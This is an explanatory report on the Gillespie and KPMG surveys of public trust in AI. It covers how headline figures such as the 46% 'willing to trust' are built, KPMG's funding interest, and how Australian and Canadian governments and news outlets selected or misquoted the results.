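# How the Gillespie and KPMG surveys of trust in AI are cited in policy debates and the media

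## What do the surveys measure, and which of their figures are quoted most?

Since 2020, a team of Australian university researchers has run surveys on public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who specialises in trust, and Steve Lockey, a research fellow, lead the work. They began it at the University of Queensland and now run it from the University of Melbourne. Governments, campaigners, companies and journalists quote the results, usually as a single percentage, such as the share of people who trust AI or the share who want it regulated.

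The first survey, in 2020, covered only Australia, and the second, in 2021, covered five countries. The third surveyed over 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The team chose countries it considered regional leaders in AI, according to the executive summary, University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023). Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, report the findings country by country. For the fourth survey, by far the largest, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Gillespie and colleagues list no later edition on their project page. The two largest studies are called here the 2023 report and the 2025 report, after their years of publication,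 but the answers were collected in 2022 for the first and mostly in 2024 for the second.

Between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country filled in the 2025 questionnaire online. The firm Dynata supplied them from survey panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, and excluded people who rushed through the questions or failed attention checks. A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a panel sample is unlikely to be more accurate.

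The samples are matched to each country's population on three traits, so they can still differ from it on others. Those from emerging economies contain too many graduates, who trust AI more than other people do. In India, 87% of respondents have a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that the wide gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remains after controlling for age and education, but this check doesn't correct the percentages for individual countries. The problem is smaller for Australia, since education levels in most of the advanced-economy samples roughly match the population.

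KPMG helped fund the 2025 report through a "Chair in Trust" partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG Australia, with further funding from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team did the research independently, while taking advice from a board of academics and industry experts. But James Mabbott, a KPMG Australia partner whom the 2023 report lists as an adviser, also sat on the 2025 advisory group, and Gillespie's chair at Queensland was named after KPMG.

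### How an answer becomes a percentage

The researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They measure it with seven questions that begin "How willing are you to…". Some ask about relying on what an AI system produces, some ask about sharing personal information with it, and one asks about trusting it. Respondents answer on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle.

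Gillespie and colleagues count people as willing to trust AI if they answer anywhere on the willing side of the scale, including "somewhat willing", and call those at the midpoint ambivalent. Worldwide in 2025, more people were willing (46%) than unwilling (35%), and 19% were ambivalent. The much-quoted 54% who are "wary" of AI include both the ambivalent and the unwilling, so "wary" is broader than "distrustful". The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* misses this distinction when it describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI".

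The answers also depend on which AI people were asked about. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four descriptions: generative AI such as chatbots, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI systems in general. Most of the questions on attitudes and regulation then referred to that description. Willingness to trust was 44% for generative AI, 52% for healthcare, 42% for hiring and 45% for AI in general. The familiar 46% is the simple average of the four, and leaving out healthcare lowers it slightly, to about 44%. The 46% figure therefore combines answers about different kinds of AI and is not a finding about ChatGPT or any other particular product.

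The surveys measure acceptance separately, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The 72% who "accept" AI include everyone who chose the middle option, "moderately". Only 33% accept it highly or completely. The 46% trust figure, by contrast, leaves out people who chose the middle option on the trust scale, "neither willing nor unwilling". There is a reason for this difference, since people who accept AI moderately do accept it, but the middle option on the trust scale doesn't express willingness. Still, a good part of the gap between 46% trust and 72% acceptance comes from counting the middle option in one figure and not the other. In Australia, 49% accept AI if "moderately" is counted and 17% if it is not.

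The surveys measure concern in the same way as acceptance. Respondents rated their concern about thirteen possible harms, from job loss to hacking, and those concerned "to a moderate extent" or more count as concerned. Australia's 78% is an overall score across the thirteen harms.

"Regular use" is the term most likely to mislead. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people intentionally use AI tools in their personal lives, work or studies, which excludes AI running unseen in an email filter or a search engine. They counted anyone who uses AI this way at least every few months as a regular user. Worldwide, 66% of people qualify. That total consists of the 38% who use AI weekly or daily and the 28% whom the researchers elsewhere call "semi-regular" users. The 38% figure is closer to what most readers would take "regular" to mean.

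Two measures concern regulation. The first is a single statement that regulation of AI is needed, with which 70% agree at least somewhat, while 17% think it is not needed and 13% are unsure. The second, behind the claim that only 43% find current laws adequate, combines four statements: that there is adequate regulation, that the law helps make AI safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. The last statement is as much about the respondent's feelings as about the law. Few respondents can have been judging actual statutes, since 83% knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country.

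Worldwide, 43% agree that safeguards are adequate, 38% disagree and 19% are neutral, so neither view has a majority. In Australia, 30% agree, 56% disagree and 14% are neutral. The claim that most people find the safeguards inadequate is therefore accurate for Australia but not for the world as a whole.

People who find the safeguards adequate also tend to trust AI, with a correlation of .67, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the researchers' statistical model of what predicts trust, belief in safeguards, combined with confidence in the institutions that use AI, has a weight of .62, against .23 for expected benefits, .11 for knowledge of AI and −.08 for perceived risks. Better laws might produce more trust, but these figures can't establish that, because people gave all the answers in one sitting and someone who already trusts AI may think the laws are good enough because of that trust.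 Gillespie and colleagues warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred".

The workplace figures have a narrower base and a very low threshold. The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and how often they had made mistakes in their work because of it. The published 66% and 56% include everyone who did not answer "never". Take out those who answered "rarely" and the shares fall to 42% for unchecked output and 31% for mistakes. The questions set no time limit, so one slip ever is enough. And since 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, 66% of AI users comes to roughly 48% of employees, or about a third of everyone surveyed. (This 66% has nothing to do with the 66% who use AI regularly. The two just happen to match.)

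### The quoted figures

Five of the seven global figures in the table below appear in a list of key findings that the press reprinted, for instance in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The Australian figures for 2025 come from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *The Australian Story* (2025), and most of them also appear in a two-page summary, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The figure quoted for Australia in 2023 is the 40% for trust at work. The general measures from that survey are given here as average scores out of 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. Gillespie and colleagues recalculated these scores to compare them with the newer answers.

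| Figure | Report | What it counts | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | | | |
| 46% willing to trust AI | 2025 | "Somewhat willing" or more | All respondents, 47 countries |
| 54% wary of AI | 2025 | 35% unwilling plus 19% at the midpoint | All respondents |
| 66% use AI regularly | 2025 | Intentional use every few months or more often | All respondents |
| 70% say regulation is needed | 2025 | "Somewhat agree" or more | All respondents |
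| 43% find current laws adequate | 2025 | Overall agreement with four statements on laws and safeguards | All respondents |
| 66% rely on AI output unchecked | 2025 | Have ever done so at work, even "rarely" | Employees who use AI at work |
| 56% make mistakes because of AI | 2025 | Have ever done so at work, even "rarely" | Employees who use AI at work |
| **Australia** | | | |
| 36% willing to trust AI | 2025 | "Somewhat willing" or more | All Australian respondents |
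| 50% use AI regularly | 2025 | Intentional use every few months or more often | All Australian respondents |
| 78% concerned | 2025 | At least moderate concern, across thirteen harms | All Australian respondents |
| 77% want regulation | 2025 | "Somewhat agree" or more | All Australian respondents |
| 30% find safeguards adequate | 2025 | Overall agreement with four statements | All Australian respondents |
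| 40% trust AI at work | 2023 | Trust in AI for work purposes | Australian employees |
| General trust: average 3.9 out of 7 | 2023 | Willingness to rely on AI output | All Australian respondents |
| Adequate safeguards: average 3.7 out of 7 | 2023 | Agreement that laws and safeguards suffice | All Australian respondents |

### Which comparisons over time are allowed

Gillespie and colleagues set limits on comparing their two surveys, which were conducted two years apart. Different people answered each time, so the surveys can show broad trends in a population but not how individuals changed their minds. Only the 17 countries in the 2023 report appear in both. The 2022 survey did not cover generative AI, and the team added or dropped items on some scales. For their own comparison, the researchers therefore left out the answers about generative AI and recalculated the scores from items that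 were the same or nearly the same in both surveys.

On this comparison, the share of people willing to rely on AI output fell from 52% to 43% across the 17 countries, and the share who see AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%. Demand for regulation stayed at 71%, and the average score for the adequacy of safeguards did not change either. The 43% is a different measure from the 46% in the table. It covers fewer countries and fewer uses of AI, and it measures only reliance, without the questions on sharing information. Comparing the 46% with a headline figure from the 2023 report means comparing different groups of countries and, in part, different questions.

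In Australia, the 40% figure from 2023 measures employees' trust in AI at work, while the 36% figure from 2025 measures all adults' trust in AI in society, so the difference is easily misread as a four-point fall in trust. In the recalculated scores, Australian employees' trust in AI at work hardly changed, from 4.1 to 4.0 out of 7. The public's willingness to rely on AI fell further, from 3.9 to 3.5, and its view of the safeguards fell from 3.7 to 3.4. Over the same two years, the share of Australian employees who use AI at work, however rarely, rose from 36% to 59%.

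## How have the surveys been used in Australian AI policy?

From June 2023 to December 2025, the Australian Government considered whether AI needed new laws. Ministers and officials repeatedly gave low public trust as a reason to act, but seldom named the survey evidence for it. The clearest official citation of the University of Queensland and KPMG research is in a briefing on public services, outside the main series of papers on regulation.

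### The 2023 consultation and the "one third" figure

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources began the process on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023). The government asked whether Australia needed further rules or voluntary measures to reduce the risks of AI and increase public trust and confidence in it, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023). Increasing trust was therefore an aim of the policy before any submissions arrived. It is unconfirmed whether the discussion paper cited the surveys in support of that aim.

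The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's briefing *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* cites the 2023 report as evidence that trust in AI is low in Australia. According to the report, 44% of Australians believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 35% think safeguards such as regulations and laws are adequate. The briefing adds that trust has risen over time as people have become more aware of AI.

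Officials used these figures on the public's general view of AI as a starting point for finding out how government agencies' use of AI would affect trust in those agencies. They did not use them to argue for new AI laws. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* explains that little was known about trust in government's own use of AI, so officials commissioned questions on it in a separate government survey. In that survey, 42% of respondents trusted agencies to use AI to deliver services faster, while 34% distrusted them to use it for personalised advice. Among people aged 18 to 24, 58% trusted agencies to speed up services with AI, compared with 27% of those aged 65 and over.

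The government's interim response to the consultation, published in January 2024, cited survey evidence that only a third of Australians think there are adequate guardrails for the design, development and deployment of AI. This became the most widely repeated figure, though lawyers and journalists often cited it without naming a survey. Higgins and Pettigrove, for example, attribute it only to "a recent survey". Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, quotes the response's central claim about trust, which is that the public has little confidence that organisations develop and use AI safely, and that this acts as a "handbrake on business adoption" and on public acceptance.

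The source of the "one third" figure is unconfirmed, but it is most likely the 2023 report. Its Australian figure for adequate safeguards was 35%, which was quoted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and in the trade press, for instance in Public Accountant's *60% of Australians don’t trust AI in the workplace*. The wording differs slightly, because the researchers asked about laws and safeguards that make the use of AI safe, whereas the government wrote about guardrails for its design, development and use. "Guardrails" was the government's own term, so officials may have paraphrased the finding. The figure could also have come from a different poll.

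The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) relies little on the figure, whatever its source, and bases its case for new rules mostly on submissions from people and organisations. Almost all submitters asked the government to do more to prevent or respond to harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. The government concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm. It promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and to work with industry on a voluntary safety standard in the meantime.

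The body of the response is also more measured about trust than the word "handbrake" suggests, listing low trust as one of five barriers to adoption. The others are a lack of skills, inadequate IT infrastructure, financial barriers and uncertainty about regulation. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the response, it said there had been over 500 submissions but gave no survey figures.

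About a fifth of the submissions came from individuals, and people who write to a government department about AI are unlikely to be typical. A survey could show what other Australians thought, and the "one third" figure suggested that dissatisfaction with the rules went well beyond the people who wrote in. Walsh, in *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*, relied instead on a poll by the research company Ipsos, in which 69% of Australians said they were nervous about AI.

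### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

In September 2024, the government proposed ten guardrails, including testing, transparency and accountability requirements, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It offered three ways to make them law: amending existing laws one area at a time, passing framework legislation that would apply across them, or creating a new AI Act.

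The paper's introduction repeats the argument from January. The department writes that public trust in AI "remains low" and that this slows adoption by businesses and organisations, but it gives no source for either claim. The next sentence, which says the community expects governments to keep AI safe, has a footnote to a different University of Queensland survey, by Saeri, Noetel and Graham. That survey covered the risks of AI and what governments should do about them. Two-thirds of its respondents, for instance, supported a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. Readers could easily mistake this survey for Gillespie and KPMG's because both come from the same university.

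Further on, the department cites research from the University of Technology Sydney on how Australian workers experience AI to support its point that they may feel excluded from decisions about it. Most of the argument for regulation, though, concerns the technology and the harm it has already done, and doesn't depend on how many Australians trust AI. Officials describe recruitment software that discriminated against women and a facial recognition error that led to an innocent man's arrest. They also argue that AI differs from simpler software because it can act autonomously and because people often can't trace how it reaches a decision.

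In March 2024, the Senate also set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report that November. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its reply until April 2026, after its policy had changed.

In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, instead recommended a pause on mandatory guardrails until the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, an article in the public policy magazine The Policymaker, argued that such reviews should improve the guardrails, not postpone them, and that public trust required regulation before harm occurred. It is unconfirmed whether the committee or the commission cited the Gillespie and KPMG surveys. The disagreement in this exchange was about timing and how much existing laws could cover,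 which a survey of public attitudes can't settle.

In December 2025 the government dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails and published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. It still says that sound legal and ethical frameworks should build trust, but the evidence about the public in its introduction concerns their use of AI. The department notes that Australia ranks third in the world in its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after adjusting for population.

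The department also lists the sources it may use to judge whether the plan is working, such as national statistics, reports on jobs and skills, a tracker of AI adoption and a report on the Australian AI industry. The list is open-ended but includes no survey of public trust. That omission is odd if low trust holds back adoption, as the government had argued since January 2024, because a fall in trust would then be an early sign that adoption could slow.

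In 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, returned to the link between trust and adoption, but cited different research. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, he welcomed a report by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a policy research organisation, and took from it the message that safety and adoption are not in competition, since people will use AI more if they can trust it. He used that message to defend the government's decision not to create a central AI regulator. He said existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own fields, while a new AI Safety Institute would identify risks and make clear who was responsible for them. He added that Australians would trust AI more if the country had its own AI industry.

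### Opposing uses of the same figures

Three years earlier, when KPMG's 2023 survey report came out, KPMG's James Mabbott said that Australians expected an independent body to regulate AI, iTnews reported in *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*. He and Charlton agreed that people needed reassurance before they would trust AI, but disagreed about the kind of institution that would provide it.

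Mabbott was also one of the four people who signed *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), KPMG Australia's submission to the government's consultation that August. They write that only two in five people believe current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI use safe. This appears to be the result for all 17 countries in the survey, since the Australian figure was closer to one in three. They use the two-in-five figure to argue that without suitable legal frameworks, distrust will persist and AI will fall short of its potential.

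KPMG wanted the government to build on existing privacy, discrimination and consumer law, remove overlaps between regulations and bring Australian rules closer to those of other countries. It warned that complicated rules could drive innovation out of Australia. But it also thought self-regulation might not be enough in the end, and suggested that Australia consider stricter rules for high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act.

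KPMG recommended public education campaigns, including education about the safeguards that already exist. Such education might help as much as changing the law if people rate the law as inadequate because they don't know what it contains. If they know the law and still find it inadequate, only changing it would help. The figure is compatible with both explanations, so it can be used to support a campaign for new legislation or one for better information.

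The law firm Gilbert + Tobin cited the 2025 results in a debate about economic growth. After the federal election in May 2025, Treasurer Jim Chalmers said he wanted Australia to embrace the opportunity of AI. Gilbert + Tobin's *Can AI jump start productivity and by how much* contrasted that ambition with the survey's findings on skills. Only 24% of Australians had received training in AI, compared with 39% worldwide and 64% in China. More than 60% said they knew little about AI, compared with 48% worldwide. On this reading, the results point to a skills shortage that training could remedy.

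Australians for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, quoted other figures from the same report in a press release shortly before the election. The Journal of Cyber Policy reproduced the release in *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The most direct criticism of the government's later policy came from Fiona Macdonald of the Centre for Future Work, who argues in *Government light touch regulation* that the hands-off approach will not produce the trust ministers say they want.

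Macdonald's evidence comes from an unnamed "2025 global survey" of 48 countries. This is almost certainly the 2025 Gillespie and KPMG report, which covered 47 countries, and the figure of 48 is probably a mistake. Macdonald says that 56% of Australians disagree that current regulation is adequate, compared with 38% worldwide, and that only 30% of Australians think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. All of these findings appear in the report.

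Macdonald criticises how employers and governments introduce AI, but does not claim that distrust keeps Australians from using it. The article cites another survey, which found that 58% of Australians over 14 had used an AI tool in the previous month. Macdonald quotes Charlton's own remark that people dislike the feeling that technology is "being done to them", and asks what the government has done about it. The National AI Plan contains no new regulation. It suggests dealing with AI at work through two existing reviews of employment law, but neither review's terms of reference mention AI. By Macdonald's account, the government's main action on AI at work in early 2026 was to convene a forum of unions, employers and officials.

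Macdonald argues that people who can't easily avoid AI at work deserve protection from it. This is a stronger argument than one that relies on the handbrake claim, because if Australians use AI widely while distrusting it, a government that cares only about adoption has little reason to worry about trust. The figure on inadequate regulation supports Macdonald's argument better than any figure on willingness to trust.

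### KPMG's interest in the results

KPMG helped fund the research, has used the results to influence government policy and advises organisations on how to govern AI. Its 2023 submission cites the survey as evidence of low trust, then recommends measures that may increase trust, including certification, auditing and impact assessment. It also recommends "assurance mechanisms", or independent checks that an AI system does what its owner claims. Such checks are close to the core business of an accounting and consulting firm, and KPMG could expect to be paid for some of them if the government made them compulsory.

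In its submission, KPMG disclosed its work with the university, its business auditing and advising other organisations, and an expanded partnership with Microsoft to use AI within KPMG itself. The firm therefore has an interest in the spread of AI as well as in its regulation, which may explain why it asked for rules that would reassure the public without making AI much harder to adopt.

KPMG has also used the research in its marketing. In a statement at the launch of the 2025 report, KPMG's John Munnelly called for stronger Australian safeguards and promoted KPMG Australia as the first organisation in the world to have its AI management certified to an international standard by the certification company BSI. Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use* reproduced his comments. The Australian summary of the findings, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025),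 carries KPMG's standard notice that some of the "services described herein" may be off limits to its audit clients.

The researchers state, however, that they worked independently, and there is no sign that KPMG changed a result. Besides KPMG's funding, Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge an Australian Government research grant for the 2023 report. If that report was the source of the "one third" figure, the government was citing research it had helped to fund.

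However, the statement covers only the research, not why KPMG chose one figure over another for a submission or a press release. KPMG also did more than fund the research. According to iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust*, KPMG and the University of Queensland jointly developed a "Trustworthy AI" framework, which KPMG then turned into a checklist for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The university therefore helped both to measure the problem and to design a tool that KPMG recommends as part of the solution.

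Surveys with other sponsors broadly agree that Australians want AI regulated, and this agreement is a better test of KPMG's influence than any statement of independence. The philanthropic foundation Minderoo polled Australians in January 2026 for its SafeAI campaign, and its *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) reports that 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones. Minderoo has its own interest in the result because it campaigns for safer AI, but it isn't an auditing firm. Since the sponsors' interests are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that KPMG's involvement produced the result.

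Responses to Minderoo's poll also depended heavily on the options offered. The 69% had to choose between strict and minimal rules. When Minderoo added a balanced approach, intended to protect people while allowing innovation, most popular was that balanced option. The Gillespie and KPMG surveys ask whether AI needs regulation, and people who want light rules can agree as readily as people who want strict ones. There is therefore good evidence that people want regulation, but not that they prefer KPMG's measures to others. Only 9% of Minderoo's respondents had heard of the AI Safety Institute, which Charlton presents as central to keeping Australians safe.

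The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet names both the university and KPMG when it cites the 2023 report. Macdonald's article names neither, so its readers are not told that an accounting and consulting firm helped to fund evidence used in the case for more regulation, and they cannot take the firm's interest into account.

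## How did the press report the results, and who used them outside Australia?

Journalists took most of their figures from press releases, so the public largely saw the results that the universities and KPMG had picked out, especially those on trust and regulation. Journalists hardly ever reported the 2025 figure for acceptance of AI, which was much higher than the one for trust.

### The two press releases

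The first release, the University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (22 February 2023), was aimed at Australians. It opens with the finding that 40% of Australians trust the use of AI at work. It then reports that 43% think their employer has practices in place for responsible use, and 44% think the benefits outweigh the risks. Near the end, Gillespie says that 70% of Australians expect AI to be regulated, that only 35% believe there are enough safeguards, and that people want an independent regulator.

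iTnews, an Australian technology news site, reversed that order. It led with the call for regulation, which its headline attributed to KPMG, and explained low trust mainly by a lack of safeguards. The article has almost no percentages, and none of those above. It does keep some comparisons from the report, such as lower trust in AI for hiring than for healthcare, and managers' greater enthusiasm for AI at work. The reporter also interviewed KPMG's James Mabbott, who said that Australia had no laws specific to AI and listed existing ones that might apply, from privacy to competition law. The trade magazine Public Accountant stayed closer to the university's angle, but turned the 40% round into a headline about the 60% who don't trust AI at work.

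iTnews also left out a finding that complicates the story of distrust. According to Gillespie in the release, Australians prefer managers to make decisions with some help from AI than with none, provided that humans stay in control.

At the end of April 2025 the University of Melbourne issued a press release for a global audience, which opened with the claim that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI. The release also gives most of the other widely quoted figures, as the table below shows, but not the 72% who accept AI. Journalists could easily have found that figure in *The age of Intelligence* (2025), KPMG's companion report for business leaders, which pairs it with the 54% who are wary. They could then have reported that most people accept AI, at least moderately, but hesitate to trust it.

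The table compares the university's release with four articles. One appeared in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, and another in IT-Online, a South African technology site. Knowles (2025) wrote the third, *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption*, for the trade site IT Brief Australia. The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld published the last, Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*.

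| 2025 figure (world) | University of Melbourne | The New Times | IT-Online | Knowles | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% use AI regularly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes ("two-thirds") |
| 83% expect benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 46% willing to trust AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 58% find AI untrustworthy | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 70% say regulation is needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
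| 43% find current laws adequate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 66% rely on AI output unchecked at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 72% accept AI | No | No | No | No | No |

Reuters cut the most. It led with the contrast between emerging economies, where three in five people trust AI, and advanced ones, where two in five do. It left out all the workplace and regulation findings, including that most people want AI regulated. Knowles kept nearly everything, reworded it, and added no independent reporting. Knowles' article also ran on IT Brief's British site.

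Reuters and Knowles reported at about the same time that 58% of people find AI untrustworthy. The figure is not in the university's release, so they probably both took it from another version of the announcement. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with KPMG's companion report, in which 56% of people see AI systems as trustworthy.

Another figure shows how closely outlets copied the release. The University of Melbourne wrote that four in five people had experienced or observed benefits from AI, and The New Times, IT-Online and Knowles all repeated "four in five". KPMG's companion report gives the share as 73%. The release's breakdown, 82% in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones, can't average four in five either, because most of the countries are advanced.

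### One release, many national versions

KPMG's national and regional firms issued the release largely unchanged, adding a local passage. In the version for Africa, KPMG's Marshal Luusa says the continent is "not just adopting AI" but "embracing it with purpose". The New Times and IT-Online printed these comments without adding any reporting. The New Times also reproduced KPMG's description of its audit, tax and advisory services. In Botswana, Mmegi presented the release text as a feature, *Study reveals global mistrust of AI*.

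The survey's only African countries were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Readers of The New Times in Rwanda and Mmegi in Botswana therefore got global averages and one firm's view of the continent, with no data from their own countries.

KPMG's Chinese firm reported the results more optimistically. It kept the University of Melbourne headline about trust as a "critical challenge", but added that Chinese respondents trust AI far more than the global average. It linked this higher trust to China's progress in AI and to the government's "AI Plus" initiative, which supports the wide use of large AI models. In a version for Kuwait, another country outside the survey, KPMG (2025) led with a dip in trust as adoption rises.

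KPMG in the Crown Dependencies, which include Jersey, was more open about the data's limits. In Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, the firm's David Watterson acknowledges that the survey had no respondents there, but argues that local organisations face similar challenges. He describes a "governance gap" between how much employees use AI and how well their employers manage it. This version also corrects the "four in five" figure to 73%.

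KPMG had local figures for the countries the survey covered. Melbourne Business School's *Country Insights* explains that the researchers published findings for all 47 countries, with one set of indicators for the public and another for employees. The New Zealand snapshot by Gillespie and colleagues shows that 34% are willing to trust AI, alongside the 48% who accept or approve of it. The snapshots therefore included the acceptance figure that the global release had left out. They also made it easy to rank countries, and a poor national ranking is more newsworthy locally than a global average.

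Canadian coverage focused on the country's ranking. KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025) appeared in June, well after the global release, and reported that Canada ranked 44th out of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada ranks among least AI literate countries in the world* (2025) focused on the training and literacy ranking. It also included an interview in which the speaker blamed slow adoption partly on how Canadians think about AI and human judgement.

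The Australian, a national newspaper, also led with a ranking. The first figure in its article, which Stockhead republished as *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries*, is the 30% of Australians who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The article also includes the views of the union leader Sally McManus and the workplace relations minister, Murray Watt, on AI at work. Neither comments on the survey, but their remarks link the findings to a dispute over whether employers should have to consult workers before introducing AI. The article mentions acceptance of AI only as one of several measures on which Australia ranks near the bottom, and gives no percentage for it. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*, written for human resources managers, uses many of the same national figures but quotes only Gillespie and KPMG.

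In New Zealand, *Kiwis embrace AI but call for tighter rules & greater trust* (Mitchell, 2025) reported the national results for the technology trade. In the most independent piece of reporting, *'Delay creates wisdom'*, HRD asked Megan Blakely, a lecturer at the University of Canterbury, about the country's slow uptake of AI. She said it wasn't a bad thing and could even become a competitive advantage. KPMG and the researchers generally treat low trust as a problem to solve, so she was challenging the premise of most other coverage. HRD also reported that 15–17% of New Zealanders and Australians have high acceptance of AI, a figure that makes both countries look more hostile to AI than the broader measure does.

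A second group of stories was about behaviour at work. The researchers encouraged this coverage. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page includes an article about the survey's 32,000 workers, with a headline saying that almost half admit to using AI inappropriately. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* led with secrecy instead, and reported that 51% of Australian workers had not been open about using AI, compared with 57% worldwide.

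*Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025), published by the broadcaster Euronews, combined workers' distrust of AI with their failure to check its output. Euronews also spoke to a KPMG managing director, so the article was more than a reprint, but KPMG was one of the survey's sponsors. The Bulgarian news agency BGNES then repeated the story in *50% of workers do not fully trust the artificial intelligence they use*, but changed "almost half" to 50% and the researchers' seven-point scale to a nine-point one.

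### Policy documents outside Australia

Citations in policy documents outside Australia are much harder to find than news stories. The two clear examples come from the Canadian government and Stanford University's annual report on AI.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government published in June 2026, cites Canada's rankings of 44th for training and literacy and 42nd for trust in the "KPMG–University of Melbourne global trust study". It adds that only 24% of Canadians have had any AI training. The government concludes from these and other figures that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on wider use of AI. It plans free introductory training for everyone, and wants the share of businesses that use AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034.

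The overall rankings may make Canada look further behind than it is. According to KPMG, Canada came 25th for trust among the 30 advanced economies, and all 17 emerging economies ranked above it. The samples from the emerging economies contain too many graduates, so it is fairer to compare Canada with other advanced economies. Canada still does badly in that comparison, ranking 28th out of 30 for AI training and literacy.

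It is less certain that low trust is holding Canadians back. On the same page, the government ranks Canada 15th in the world for individual use of AI and calls this "respectable". Low trust might still deter businesses, but a survey of the general public can't show that.

Three months later, in *Building Trust through Governance*, the Canadian commentators Coutinho and Potts (2026) criticised the choice of figures. They point out that the same survey found that 79% of Canadians were concerned about negative outcomes from AI and 75% favoured regulation. They argue that the government puts literacy and adoption ahead of effective governance. They want it to assess its readiness for AI with a method developed by UNESCO, and to require ethical impact assessments for AI products submitted for its planned "trusted AI" certificate.

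Canada's strategy also promises new privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for the country's AI Safety Institute. But the page that cites the survey has no figure on regulation, so the evidence there mainly supports training. The Canadian and Australian governments both treat trust as a condition for adoption, though Australian ministers quoted a figure about inadequate guardrails, while the Canadian government chose figures about what people know.

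After the government adopted the literacy ranking that KPMG had publicised, KPMG cited it again in its commentary on the strategy, *Canadian national AI strategy* (2026). The sentence citing the ranking credits "KPMG International research" and does not mention the university. In the commentary's advice to businesses, a KPMG partner recommends that organisations invest in retraining their staff.

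The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites the survey to describe AI in the workplace. In the survey, 58% of employees use AI at least semi-regularly and 53% trust it for work. More than 80% use it in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The report contrasts this with data on whole populations, in which AI use tends to be higher in richer countries.

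Stanford HAI also warns that online samples can contain too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, and gives Nigeria as an example. None of the news articles in the table above mentions this problem, although it affects the contrast between emerging and advanced economies that Reuters put first. For public views on regulation, Stanford HAI cites other surveys, including some by the Pew Research Center.

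Some international bodies have their own survey data. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses its own Trust Survey in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* to discuss how people feel about governments using AI. UNDP, the UN's development agency, polled people in 21 countries for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. Neither body is known to have cited the Gillespie and KPMG surveys. It is unconfirmed whether the European Union, the World Economic Forum, the British and Irish governments or the International AI Safety Report have done so. The Forum did work with KPMG on a 2025 plan for "intelligent economies", which KPMG cites in its companion report.

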